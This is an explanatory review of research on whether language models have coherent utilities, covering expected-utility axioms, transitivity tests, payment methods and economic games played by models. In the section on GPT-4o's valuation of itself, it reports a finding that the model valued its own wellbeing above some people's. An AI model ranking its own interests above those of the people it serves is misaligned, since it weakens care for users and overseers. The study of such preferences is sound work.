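Measuring an agent's utilities with lotteries requires the agent to obey, at least roughly, the four axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. A concern for fair chances can be a good reason to violate independence. But if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or changes its answer when the order of the options is switched, it is unclear what utilities it has. Researchers who have tested language models for these faults disagree about how common they are.

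### The money-pump argument

One reason to expect consistency is that others can exploit an agent that lacks it. Suppose an agent prefers (10, 0) to (5, 5), (5, 5) to (0, 16), and (0, 16) to (10, 0). It starts with (10, 0). A trader offers it (0, 16) in exchange for (10, 0) and a small fee, then (5, 5) for (0, 16) and a fee, then (10, 0) for (5, 5) and a fee. The agent accepts each time and ends up where it started, minus three fees. The argument that a rational agent has no such cycle needs five premises:

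1. An agent that strictly prefers one option to another will pay some small fee to swap.
2. Its preferences stay the same during the trades and don't depend on what it held or gave up before.
3. It judges each trade by itself, without looking ahead to the next.
4. A trader is able to offer the trades in this order.
5. A rational agent doesn't follow a course that is certain to leave it worse off than another course open to it.

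The third premise is easy to reject, since an agent that foresees all three trades can refuse the first. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate money pumps that also work against agents with foresight.

The second premise matters more for social preferences. After every win, a trader could charge a small fee to the agent that always wants to flip the coin again. The agent can stop this money pump only if its preferences depend on past chances, which the premise rules out.

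Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is about rational agents. To predict that language models will be consistent, we also need to assume that training or competition removes patterns that others can exploit. That premise is less obvious for a model that acts on somebody's behalf because, as Buchanan and Foster point out, the counterparty extracts the wealth from the person who delegated the decision, not from the model.

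The argument also doesn't support all four axioms. In the 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that an agent can avoid sure loss without complete preferences. Suppose an agent prefers (10, 0) to (9, 0) but has no preference between either of these and (5, 5). This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because an agent that is indifferent between (10, 0) and (5, 5) must prefer (5, 5) to (9, 0). A trader might get the agent to swap (10, 0) for (5, 5), and then (5, 5) for (9, 0), so that it loses a point and gets nothing in return. The agent can avoid this loss by never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already given up. It then keeps (5, 5), and it still doesn't rank (5, 5) against the other two.

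No single utility function describes an agent with such gaps in its preferences, so the agent has no definite weight w on the third party. An experimenter can look for a gap by slightly improving one of the options. If a model splits its answers evenly between (10, 0) and (5, 5), the experimenter replaces (10, 0) with (11, 0). If the model was indifferent, it should now choose (11, 0) over (5, 5) about as often as it chooses (11, 0) over (10, 0). If it chooses (11, 0) over (10, 0) almost every time but still splits evenly between (11, 0) and (5, 5), it probably has a gap.

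### Utilities fitted to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models have utility functions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They asked most questions ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

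Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. They then repeatedly added pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

They used a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome has a mean utility μ and its own variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

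P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the means differ by 1, the model chooses the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time when both variances are 0.5, and 69% of the time when both are 2. Unlike the logit formula, this one allows a larger variance for outcomes that a model judges less consistently.

Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately. In the largest models, the probability of a preference cycle among three randomly drawn outcomes was below 1%, compared with 25% for an agent that decided every pair by tossing a coin.

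A low rate of cycles is easy to achieve with such a varied list, though, because three outcomes can't form a cycle if one is obviously the worst, as an asteroid impact usually will be. Choices between allocations that differ by a few points would be a harder test.

### Do lotteries get their expected utility?

Mazeika and colleagues then added lotteries to the options. Some had explicit probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. For others, the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as with a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election, which is a lottery over the party's possible candidates. They fitted a separate utility to each lottery and compared it with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

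The mean difference between the two figures was smaller in more capable models for both kinds of lottery. When the model had to supply the probabilities, this difference had a correlation of −0.68 with the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

This comparison isn't quite a test of the axioms, because an agent can obey all four and still show an error. The scale of the fitted utilities comes from how often a model chooses one outcome over another, while expected utility theory takes its scale from indifference between lotteries, and the two scales can differ. Suppose an agent's utilities for nothing and a car are 0 and 1, but the frequencies of its choices reflect the square roots of its utilities. The fitted utilities for nothing and the car are still 0 and 1, which average 0.5. A coin flip between them has a true utility of 0.5 but a fitted utility of 0.71, so the comparison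 gives an error of 0.21 although the agent has violated no axiom.

A model can have a small average error and still violate the axioms on particular lotteries, such as those of the Allais paradox. Some of the trend may also be statistical, since small models give noisier answers and all their fitted utilities are less accurate. The results are good evidence that more capable models take probabilities into account in roughly the right way, but weaker evidence that they satisfy independence.

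The outcomes include benefits to the model and benefits to others, but Mazeika and colleagues report only the average error over all lotteries. We therefore don't know how large the error is when the two kinds of benefit conflict.

### GPT-4o's valuation of itself

In a separate experiment without risk, Mazeika and colleagues did compare benefits to a model with benefits to people. The outcomes were amounts of wellbeing, measured in quality-adjusted life years, for various people and AI systems. For each recipient they fitted a curve to the utility of N years:

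U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Mazeika and colleagues then calculated how many years for one recipient are as good as a given number for another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. The researchers call GPT-4o selfish on this basis.

We cannot infer from the calculated exchange rate which gambles GPT-4o would take with its own wellbeing or anyone else's. The rate can also make a moderate preference look extreme. When two recipients have the same a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). If b₁ exceeds b₂ by 0.7, the rate is 2 to 1 when a is 1, but about 10 to 1 when a is 0.3. In both cases, if the combined noise has a standard deviation of 1, the model picks the favoured recipient only 76% of the time when both would get the same number of years. It is also very unclear what a year of healthy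 life would be for GPT-4o.

### The dispute over forced choice and option order

Critics of the study objected to the forced choice. A person who finds a question absurd, or would rather have neither option, must still pick one, and the answer may have little to do with what that person would do in a real situation. Defenders replied that forced choice is a common method in behavioural economics and that a random utility model handles indifference correctly, because evenly split choices produce equal utilities. They also argued that meaningless answers would not fit the theory so well. The critics answered that models may be consistent within one questionnaire and behave differently elsewhere, which the questionnaire can't rule out.

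The order of the options sometimes determines a model's answer, as others noticed and Mazeika and colleagues confirm in an appendix. When GPT-4o has no clear preference between two outcomes, it tends to answer A whichever outcome comes first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues see this as the models' way of expressing indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000.

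If a model always answers "A" whichever option is listed first, averaging over the two orders records an even split between the options. Utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted new choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging, which supports treating such answers as an even split.

But a gap of the kind Thornley describes would produce the same answers. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,500 to the car. If it instead answers A in both orders over a wide range of sums, it has no exact price for the car. It can't be indifferent between the car and every sum in that range, because it prefers more money to less.

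Averaging over the two orders can also hide a preference. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 1 unit of log odds, and listing an option first adds 4 units to its log odds. The model then chooses x 99% of the time when x comes first (log odds of 5) and 5% of the time when it comes second (log odds of −3). The average is 52%, which looks like indifference, but without the effect of position the model would choose x 73% of the time.

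We can recover the preference by averaging the log odds instead of the probabilities, which gives (5 − 3)/2 = 1. This requires probabilities precise enough to distinguish 99% from 100%. A model's token probabilities are precise enough, but estimates from ten repetitions are not.

### Strict tests of transitivity

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on a task that psychologists use to look for cycles in people's preferences. The task has five sets of five gambles. In one set, the gambles range in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. People who ignore small differences in probability may choose the larger prize in every neighbouring pair but the better chance when they compare the two ends, which completes a cycle. The models made 60,000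 choices in total, across both orders of each pair, six formats and ten random seeds.

Song and colleagues checked two conditions:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: an agent that chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.
- The mixture model: the agent draws a complete ranking at random before each choice, which implies P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

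An agent whose three probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 meets the first condition but not the second, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2.

Clear violations were rare. Song and colleagues counted 11, all in the chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. This count may make the base versions look better than they are. They combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always picks the first gamble listed is recorded as choosing each gamble 50% of the time. Such a model has no violations under their statistical criterion, even though it has no preferences among the gambles.

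In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short stories in which somebody violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven principles at six levels of severity. They tested the two orders of the stories separately, so each model answered 12 sets of questions. They switched reasoning off and read the choice probabilities from the first token.

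In 36 of the 60 sets, the models' majority answers fit a single ranking of the principles. Choosing at random between each pair of seven items would produce a consistent ranking in only about one set in 400. But only 8 sets met the stricter standard of following the ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair, and only 13 satisfied the mixture model. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and 6 meeting the 90% standard.

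The order of the stories had a large effect. Wasson and colleagues compared the results from the two orders for each model and level of severity, and reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 comparisons.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models had a perfectly transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Gemini's averages satisfied the mixture model although none of its 12 sets did. A small example with invented numbers shows how averaging can create order:

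| Choice | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| y over z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| x over z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In each order, the majority answers form a cycle. The averages rank x above y and y above z, but the agent doesn't follow this ranking in either order.

Some of the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found may have arisen this way, because they too averaged over orders. Averaging is still a reasonable way to cancel the effect of position, but researchers should also report the results for each order, so that readers can see whether the average ranking describes any choices the model actually makes.

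### Gambles with and without reasoning

All these models answered without first writing out their reasoning. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models with and without reasoning on a questionnaire about all four axioms. A larger share of decisions complied with the axioms when models reasoned before answering, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality and that using them in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

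In one task from a more detailed study of a single reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, the model chose between a sure sum S and a gain G with probability p. It switched to the gamble almost exactly where p × G exceeded S, as an agent maximizing expected value would. Its estimated utility for money was nearly a straight line, and it weighted probabilities almost as stated.

Any agent that maximizes expected value satisfies the four axioms. Reasoning may therefore help models satisfy them in gambles for money, which have a textbook answer that a model can work out. A lottery over allocations has no such answer, because the numbers don't determine how much the third party's points should count. A reasoning model might still apply a formula, such as adding both parties' expected payoffs, which would make its choices consistent with w = 1. It might also use a different principle in each conversation.

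Tak and colleagues also told the model to feel certain emotions. This lowered its compliance with the axioms only slightly, but a prompt that induced mild fear made it refuse every gamble. A model can thus be consistent under each prompt while its attitude to risk varies greatly between prompts.

Buchanan and Foster required single-token answers, which left no room for reasoning, but their models still almost never chose a portfolio that was worse in both return and risk. The models also ranked portfolios transitively and responded smoothly to gradual changes. Buchanan and Foster's measure of completeness is the probability that a model answers with one of the permitted labels, so a model could score perfectly on it and still have gaps in its preferences.

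The models did worse when the menu changed in irrelevant ways. A model could value a portfolio differently when it moved to another position or when a clearly worse third portfolio was added. Under the logit formula, the odds between two options don't depend on the other options. If a model chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%, and a bad third option then attracts 10% of the choices, A and B should fall to 54% and 36%.

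Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected utility theory doesn't require this property, which is different from the independence axiom. When a new option is added, the theory requires only that the ranking of A and B stay the same.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not, and that this instability is visible only when the model is close to indifferent between its options. This is a serious problem for measuring utilities with lotteries, because a probability equivalent is a point of indifference.

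Their tests didn't cover the independence axiom itself. An agent that scores each portfolio by its mean minus 0.3 times its variance ranks portfolios transitively and never picks one with a lower mean and a higher variance than another option. But it gives a coin flip between 0 and 10 a score of 5 − 0.3 × 25 = −2.5, which is less than the score of a sure 0. It therefore prefers a sure 0 to the coin flip even though it prefers 10 to 0, which violates independence.

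### Amounts that don't add up

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to state sums of money instead of making choices. The models read a description of a user's preferences and then valued flights, apartments and hotel rooms on the user's behalf. Some questions asked for the most the user would pay for an item. Others presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

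A model's valuations of individual options should agree with its direct comparisons between them. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $200 for room A and $260 for room B. If A costs $150 and B costs $180, the user gains $50 from A and $80 from B. In a direct comparison, the model's answer should then be that B could cost $30 more before the user became indifferent between the rooms. Direct comparisons must also add up. If B is better than A by $30 and C is better than B by $20, C must be better than A by $50.

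For each set of items, Ford and colleagues looked for the dollar values that best fit all of a model's average answers. Large discrepancies remained, particularly between the two kinds of question. These discrepancies are in the averages, so asking each question more often doesn't remove them.

This is compatible with the finding that large models are mostly transitive. If a model judges B to be $10 better than A, C $10 better than B and C $50 better than A, its ranking is consistent even though the amounts don't add up. But the results are a reason not to measure w by asking a model how much a third party's payoff is worth to it.

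### What a finite test can show

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes basing such tests on theorems that state exactly which choices are consistent with a theory. One example is Afriat's theorem, the basis of the GARP tests. If a model's choices satisfy the conditions of such a theorem, no other test of the same choices can show that they conflict with the theory. The researcher also doesn't need correct answers to compare the choices with.

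As Andrews notes, some axioms place no restrictions on choices among a finite set of options. Continuity is an example, because no finite number of answers can violate it. A model's score for continuity must therefore measure something else, such as how smoothly its answers change.

For choices under risk, Andrews suggests a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. An agent buys points that pay out only if a coin lands on heads, and points that pay out only if it lands on tails. Suppose it makes these purchases:

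| Budget | Price of heads points | Price of tails points | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2 | 1 | 20 heads, 10 tails |
| 500 tokens | 1 | 2 | 100 heads, 200 tails |

The purchases satisfy GARP, because the small budget could never have paid for the larger purchase. But they conflict with expected utility if the agent is risk-averse or risk-neutral. The first purchase makes sense only if the agent believes heads is at least twice as likely as tails, and the second only if it believes the reverse, so no fixed belief about the coin fits both.

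This theorem covers choices where each side of the coin gives one payoff. In a lottery over allocations, each side gives two, one for each party, so the test would need to be extended.

Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because a forecaster and a shopper need not have the same beliefs and tastes. A model can pass the test and still have bad goals. Buchanan and Foster show how easily this can happen, since they could fine-tune a model to almost any level of risk aversion they chose.

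### Why the verdicts differ

Andrews's own survey of the literature includes both verdicts. It cites Tak and colleagues for widespread violations of the axioms, and Mazeika and colleagues for the finding that larger models largely satisfy them. The experiments differ in what the models chose between and how they answered:

| Study | Objects of choice | Form of answer | Own payoff against another's |
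|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 varied outcomes, and lotteries | A or B | Only without risk |
| Song and colleagues | Gambles for money | One token | No |
| Tak and colleagues | Gambles for money | Choice, with or without reasoning | No |
| Buchanan and Foster | Financial portfolios | One token | No |
| Ford and colleagues | Flights, apartments and hotel rooms for a user | Sums of money | No |
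| Wasson and colleagues | Violations of moral principles | First-token probabilities | No |

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. A set of seven moral principles contains 35 triples. If each triple independently had a 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of the sets would contain at least one cycle and fail a strict test. In the experiment by Wasson and colleagues, 40% of the sets failed. Models with cycles in less than 1% of triples may therefore be about as consistent as models that fail in 40% of sets.

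The difficulty of the questions also matters. Wasson and colleagues had models compare violations of similar severity, whereas the 500 outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues ranged from kayaks to asteroids. Reasoning explains differences within the results of Tak and colleagues, but it can't explain why models look more transitive in the Mazeika study than in the Wasson study, since neither let them reason first.

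None of the six experiments reports results for risky choices in which a model trades off its own payoff against someone else's. Only the questionnaire by Tak and colleagues tests the independence axiom directly, and its gambles involve no other party. A model could pass that test and still violate independence when another party is involved, because fairness gives it a reason to do so only in that case.

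An experimenter can test whether a third party's payoffs lead a model to violate independence by asking the same questions with and without the third party. The model first chooses between 40 points for sure and a 50% chance of 100 points, and then between a 50% chance of 40 and a 25% chance of 100. Unless the model is indifferent, independence requires it to choose the 40-point option both times or the 100-point option both times. The experimenter then repeats both questions with a third party who gets 100 points whenever the model gets none. Independence still requires the two choices to match, so a model that is consistent only in the first version is reacting to the third party's payoffs.

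## What counts as a model's own payoff

All these tests assume that the agent values the points it receives. Experimenters can easily arrange this with people by exchanging the points for money. There is no equally obvious reward for a language model, and if the model doesn't value its points, its choices can't show what it would give up for somebody else.

### How payment reveals what people want

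Experimental economists pay their participants because of induced value theory, which the economist Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out. Money can give value to something that otherwise has none, such as a token. If someone earns M(x, y) dollars from x red and y blue tokens, and u is their utility from money, then the rate at which they will trade one colour for the other is:

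(u′ · ∂M/∂x) / (u′ · ∂M/∂y) = (∂M/∂x) / (∂M/∂y)

The unknown u′ cancels as long as it is positive, so the experimenter knows how the participant values the tokens without knowing how much the participant likes money.

The method rests on three conditions:

- More is better (nonsatiation): if the choice costs nothing, a person always takes the option that pays more.
- Pay depends on choice (saliency): the person's decisions determine the reward, and the person understands how. A fee for showing up doesn't count.
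- Pay outweighs other motives (dominance): the reward is large enough to make up for effort, boredom and the like.

Healy's course slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), list privacy as a further condition in Smith's later work. Participants should know only their own payoffs, which keeps envy and generosity out of market experiments. An experiment on social preferences has to drop this condition, because participants must know what the other party gets. It also needs a narrower form of dominance, in which money outweighs boredom but not concern for the other party.

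Imaginary money sometimes works too. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) notes that people may enjoy making a pretend profit, which does the experiment no harm if they always enjoy a larger profit more. But he warns that results with imaginary money are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task.

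Evidence from dictator games is mixed on whether people are more generous when payment is hypothetical. *Shall we pay all* reports an experiment in which hypothetical payment produced far fewer selfish players and far more who divided equally. Paying only some of the participants gave much the same results as paying everyone. However, *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024) cites two earlier studies that found no significant difference between real and hypothetical payment. The points and dollars in the experiments on models described so far were hypothetical, so if models resemble the people in the first experiment, their measured generosity is too high.

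### Paying for one decision out of many

When participants make many decisions, experimenters usually pay for only one, chosen at random. Andreoni and Miller did this, as did Exley. If experimenters paid for every decision, someone who had been generous in the first might feel free to be selfish in the second.

Paying people for one randomly drawn question gives them a reason to answer truthfully if their preferences satisfy statewise monotonicity. That is, they prefer one set of answers to another if it gives them something at least as good whichever question is drawn, and something better for at least one question. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) prove in *Incentives in Experiments* that, under this assumption alone, random payment is essentially the only method that makes truthful answers optimal.

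The assumption is close to the independence axiom. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two questions counts, and the agent has chosen r in one of them. Choosing between p and q in the other then means choosing between a half-and-half mixture of p and r and a half-and-half mixture of q and r. If the agent treats each mixture as a single lottery, a truthful answer requires independence. An agent that cares about fair chances may therefore answer untruthfully.

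Take the earlier agent with a = 1, b = 0.6 and d = 0.9, and give it two questions:

- (5, 5) or (10, 0)?
- (0, 0) or (0, 10)?

The agent picks the equal allocation when asked either question alone. If a coin flip decides which answer counts, choosing the equal allocation in both questions is worth 2.5 to the agent, while choosing (10, 0) in the first and (0, 10) in the second recreates the Apart coin flip, which is worth 4.2. The agent therefore changes both answers, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that it is selfish in the first question and generous in the second.

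Some people may do this. In the experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni, the preference for randomizing appeared whether or not the other party knew about the choice. According to *Separated Decisions*, random payment can fail when people see a whole price list at once, but it works when they see the rows on separate screens in random order. This separation also makes people switch back and forth more often, and these inconsistencies must come from their preferences.

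Asking each question in a separate conversation isolates the decisions better than showing them on separate screens. A model that sees only one question can't combine its answers into a fair lottery, unless it learns from the prompt that other questions exist. This solves the problem of many decisions but doesn't establish what the model stands to gain from any of them.

### Selfishness, role-play or loyalty

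Suppose a model has to choose between (10, 0) and (6, 6), and it picks (10, 0). What this means depends on who receives the 10:

| Who receives the first payoff | Choosing (10, 0) suggests | Choosing (6, 6) suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A character in the prompt, such as "player A" | Playing the part of someone who wants to win | Playing the part of someone fair |
| The running system, as tokens, computing time or continued operation | Selfishness | Giving up something of its own |
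| The user for whom the model acts | Loyalty to the user | Helping the third party at the user's expense |

A utility function with three parties shows how much the difference matters. Let s be the model's own payoff, x the user's and y the third party's:

u = s + vx + wy

Here v is the weight on the user. Consider a model with v = 2 and w = 1, which values the third party's points as much as its own and the user's points twice as much. If the first payoff goes to the user, (10, 0) is worth 20 and (6, 6) is worth 18, so the model picks (10, 0). If the first payoff goes to the model, they are worth 10 and 12, so it picks (6, 6).

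The first answer depends on the ratio w/v, which is 1/2, although w itself is 1. A researcher who mistakes the user's payoff for the model's own would wrongly conclude from this answer that w is below 2/3. Researchers should therefore ask the same question with each recipient in turn.

Role-play requires a different check, in which the experimenter keeps the model in the role of player A but changes the prompt's description of player A's goals. If the model's answers change to match the description, they measure how the model portrays a character.

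### Whether the conditions can hold for a model

More points are better for a character that wants to win, and more money is usually better for a user, but it is much less clear that more of anything is better for the running system. A person can spend their earnings after the experiment, but the conversation in which a model earned its reward may be over before anyone delivers it. If the experimenter uses the reward for a later conversation with the same model, we have to decide whether the recipient is the model that made the choice or a third party.

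Saliency is also hard to achieve. A prompt can explain how the payoff depends on the answer, but the model usually can't check that the experimenter will deliver the payoff. A human participant can see the cash and remember whether earlier experimenters paid as promised, while a model without memory across conversations can't learn from experience whether experimenters keep their word.

When other motives outweigh the money in a human experiment, the experimenter can pay more. Offering a model more points won't help if it doesn't value points. Its training may also have taught it to sound fair or to give the answer the questioner seems to want, and these habits could determine its choice whatever the payoff.

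If the conditions fail, we can't interpret the weight on the third party's payoff. Suppose we write utility as αx + βy, where x is the agent's payoff and y is the third party's, instead of fixing the value of the agent's own point at 1. The weight on the third party's payoff is then w = β/α. As α approaches zero, even a slight tendency to help the third party makes w very large.

For example, an agent with α = 0.02 and β = 0.04 has w = 2, which looks like extraordinary altruism. But with λ = 1 in the logit formula, it takes 10 extra points for itself only 55% of the time when no one else's payoff changes. Experiments should therefore include questions where only the agent's own payoff changes, such as a choice between (10, 5) and (6, 5), and report how strongly the model responds to that change.

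The third party's payoff is easier to make real than the model's, because the experimenter can donate money to a charity. But if only the third party's payoff is real, the model gives up nothing by being generous.

### Johnson and Obradovich's token experiment

In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) made an early attempt to pay models. In December 2022 they tested four OpenAI language models, all now obsolete. The most capable was text-davinci-003, and the others were text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 and text-ada-001. The reward was tokens, the units of text by which OpenAI charged for its models, and the prompt promised to buy them "to use your services".

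The first task was a control with no third party. In one version, the model would get no tokens if it wrote "0" but could accept up to X by writing a number. In the other, it would get X tokens if it wrote "0" but could refuse some or all of them. X ranged over every whole number from 10 to 1,000. The best answer was X in the first version and 0 in the second, so a model that always copied the largest or smallest number couldn't succeed in both.

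The two versions exposed exactly this kind of failure. The table shows how often each model took all the tokens, leaving out unintelligible answers:

| Model | Could accept tokens | Could refuse tokens |
|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 0.4% | 64% |
| text-babbage-001 | 37% | 0.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 2% | 31% |
| text-davinci-003 | 87% | 98% |

Judged on the first version alone, text-babbage-001 would have seemed to have some interest in tokens, as would text-ada-001 on the second alone. Only text-davinci-003 took the maximum in most trials of both versions.

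In the dictator game that followed, the model could share its X tokens with one of the other three models, with the experimenter or with a charity. Depending on the recipient, the experimenter promised to use the shared tokens with the other model, keep their monetary value or donate it. The median share text-davinci-003 gave was 32–36% for the other models, 22% for the experimenter and 24% for the charity. The weaker models mostly shared a single token, the minimum the prompt suggested. Since they had failed the control task, their small gifts aren't evidence that they were selfish.

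Johnson and Obradovich describe the behaviour of text-davinci-003 as consistent with self-interest and altruism. They compare its greater generosity towards other models to favouring one's own group or, more cautiously, one's kin. But tokens shared with another OpenAI model still paid for OpenAI's services, while tokens shared with the experimenter or the charity became money for somebody else. A model that preferred to keep tokens in use as tokens, or to keep the money with OpenAI, would also share more with other models.

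It is also doubtful that the tokens benefited the model. Buying them meant processing more text, which is like offering a person more work without extra pay. The control task shows that text-davinci-003 usually chose the larger quantity, but it might have done so with anything countable. A second control could offer something worthless, such as blank forms. If a model takes as many blank forms as tokens, its choice of tokens is weak evidence that it values them.

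### What a real stake would require

A convincing experiment would need a reward that the experimenter actually delivers and that the model has some reason to expect. When the choice affects nothing else, the model should choose more of the reward over less across several wordings, but should not do the same with worthless substitutes. Experimenters could look for such a reward among outcomes that the model has preferred in other choices.

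Developers can offer a model payoffs that outside researchers can't, because they control how long it stays in service and what it may refuse to do. A developer could ask a model to choose between a change in its own treatment, such as permission to end abusive conversations, and a benefit to users, such as longer answers. But if the developer doesn't act on the answer, the choice is hypothetical, like the choices that led Mazeika and colleagues to conclude that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above some people's. A model trained to be helpful may also put users first because it expects its developer to approve, even if it would choose differently when the choice had consequences.

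These two benefits have no common unit, but a probability equivalent can still compare them. If the model is indifferent between longer answers for users for certain and a 40% chance of the permission, with no change otherwise, its utility gain from the longer answers is 40% of its gain from the permission. This measures a sacrifice only if the developer runs the lottery and carries out the result.

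### Offers to people and to other AI systems

The third party's identity can matter as much as the agent's own payoff. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) varied both in the ultimatum game, where a responder can reject the proposer's offer and leave both players with nothing. The researchers told six models either "You have $10 to distribute between yourself and a person" or that a user had $10 to distribute and needed advice. The responder was a person or another AI, and the hypothetical pot ranged from $10 to $10,000.

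The table gives the average share offered and the estimated effects of the two changes, in percentage points:

| Model | Average offer | Advising a user instead of playing for itself | Human instead of AI responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33% | −13 | +27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | −1 | −24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | −10 | +7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | −5 | +13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −72 | −2 |
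| Mistral 7B | 62% | +1 | +7 |

Four of the six models offered more to people than to AI systems, the opposite of what text-davinci-003 did in the token experiment. But a proposer in an ultimatum game may offer more because it cares about the responder or because it expects a lower offer to be rejected. Suppose a proposer cares only about its own payoff and believes that an AI will accept $1 out of $10, while a person is certain to accept $4 but has only an even chance of accepting $1. It offers the AI $1 and the person $4, because keeping $6 for certain is better than an even chance of keeping $9.

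With a $10 pot and an AI responder, the estimates for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it would offer about 92% of the pot when playing for itself and 20% when advising a user. The risk of rejection doesn't easily explain this gap, because the responder can reject the offer in both cases. The model may have put more weight on the user's money than on its own, as in the example with v = 2, or it may have put no weight on hypothetical dollars that were supposedly its own.

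The averages in the table also hide interactions. Gemma 3 offered 15 points more as an adviser when the responder was an AI and 17 points less when the responder was a person, so the two effects nearly cancel out in the average.

Offers above half are hard to explain as selfish strategy, because most responders would accept an equal split. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training for helpfulness and politeness makes models too generous. The models' explanations also suggest extreme caution. Mistral, for example, advised one user to keep $1 and offer $9 to make acceptance as likely as possible. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model chose its offer.

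They also calculate that the models gave up a large share of the proposer's possible earnings, especially against people. This share does not measure generosity, because a proposer can also lose earnings by offering too little. They assume that a person accepts offers of at least 25% and rejects lower ones, so a proposer can keep at most 75%. A proposer who offers half loses a third of this maximum, while one who offers 20% is rejected and loses all of it.

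### What refusing an offer shows

The responder's decision is better evidence of a social preference, because nobody moves after it. Araujo and Uhlig also asked the models for the lowest share they would accept, for themselves or for a user. The average was 0.2% for GPT-5 mini, 10% for Llama 3.3 70B and 47% for Mistral 7B.

An agent that rejects positive offers gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the other party's. If m is the lowest share it accepts, the weighted sum gives m + w(1 − m) = 0, so w = −m/(1 − m). The Fehr–Schmidt function gives a = m/(1 − 2m) when m is below one half. A minimum of 10% corresponds to mild spite (w = −0.11) or a mild aversion to being behind (a = 0.125). Mistral's average minimum corresponds to w = −0.88 or a ≈ 7, both extreme.

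Yet Mistral offered 62% on average when it was the proposer. A spiteful agent wouldn't do this, and neither would an agent that hates to get less than the other player, unless it feared that the responder would reject an equal split. A simpler explanation is that the model treats the two roles as separate questions, and may state a high minimum as a bargaining position.

### What people expect from a model that acts for them

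A model that splits a user's money equally may not be disloyal, because the user may want a fair division. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how appropriate each of the eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds was in a dictator game. Half rated the choices of a human dictator, and the other half rated those of a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

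Participants could earn a bonus for giving the most common answer to a randomly chosen question. The bonus is meant to elicit the shared norm rather than each person's own opinion, and it gives participants a real stake.

The equal split had the highest average rating for both kinds of dictator. But participants rated eight of the eleven divisions as less appropriate when the model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rating fell by 0.21 when the recipient got £4 and by 0.20 when the recipient got £5, which was the equal split. Since even the equal split's rating fell by that much, participants seem to have objected partly to the delegation and not only to stinginess. Ratings for the two kinds of dictator didn't differ significantly when the recipient got £8 or more.

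In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. Overall, they found it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. They found it more appropriate for a person to reject a model's offer than to reject another person's, but the differences were clear only for offers above half. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't object to machines enforcing norms of fairness.

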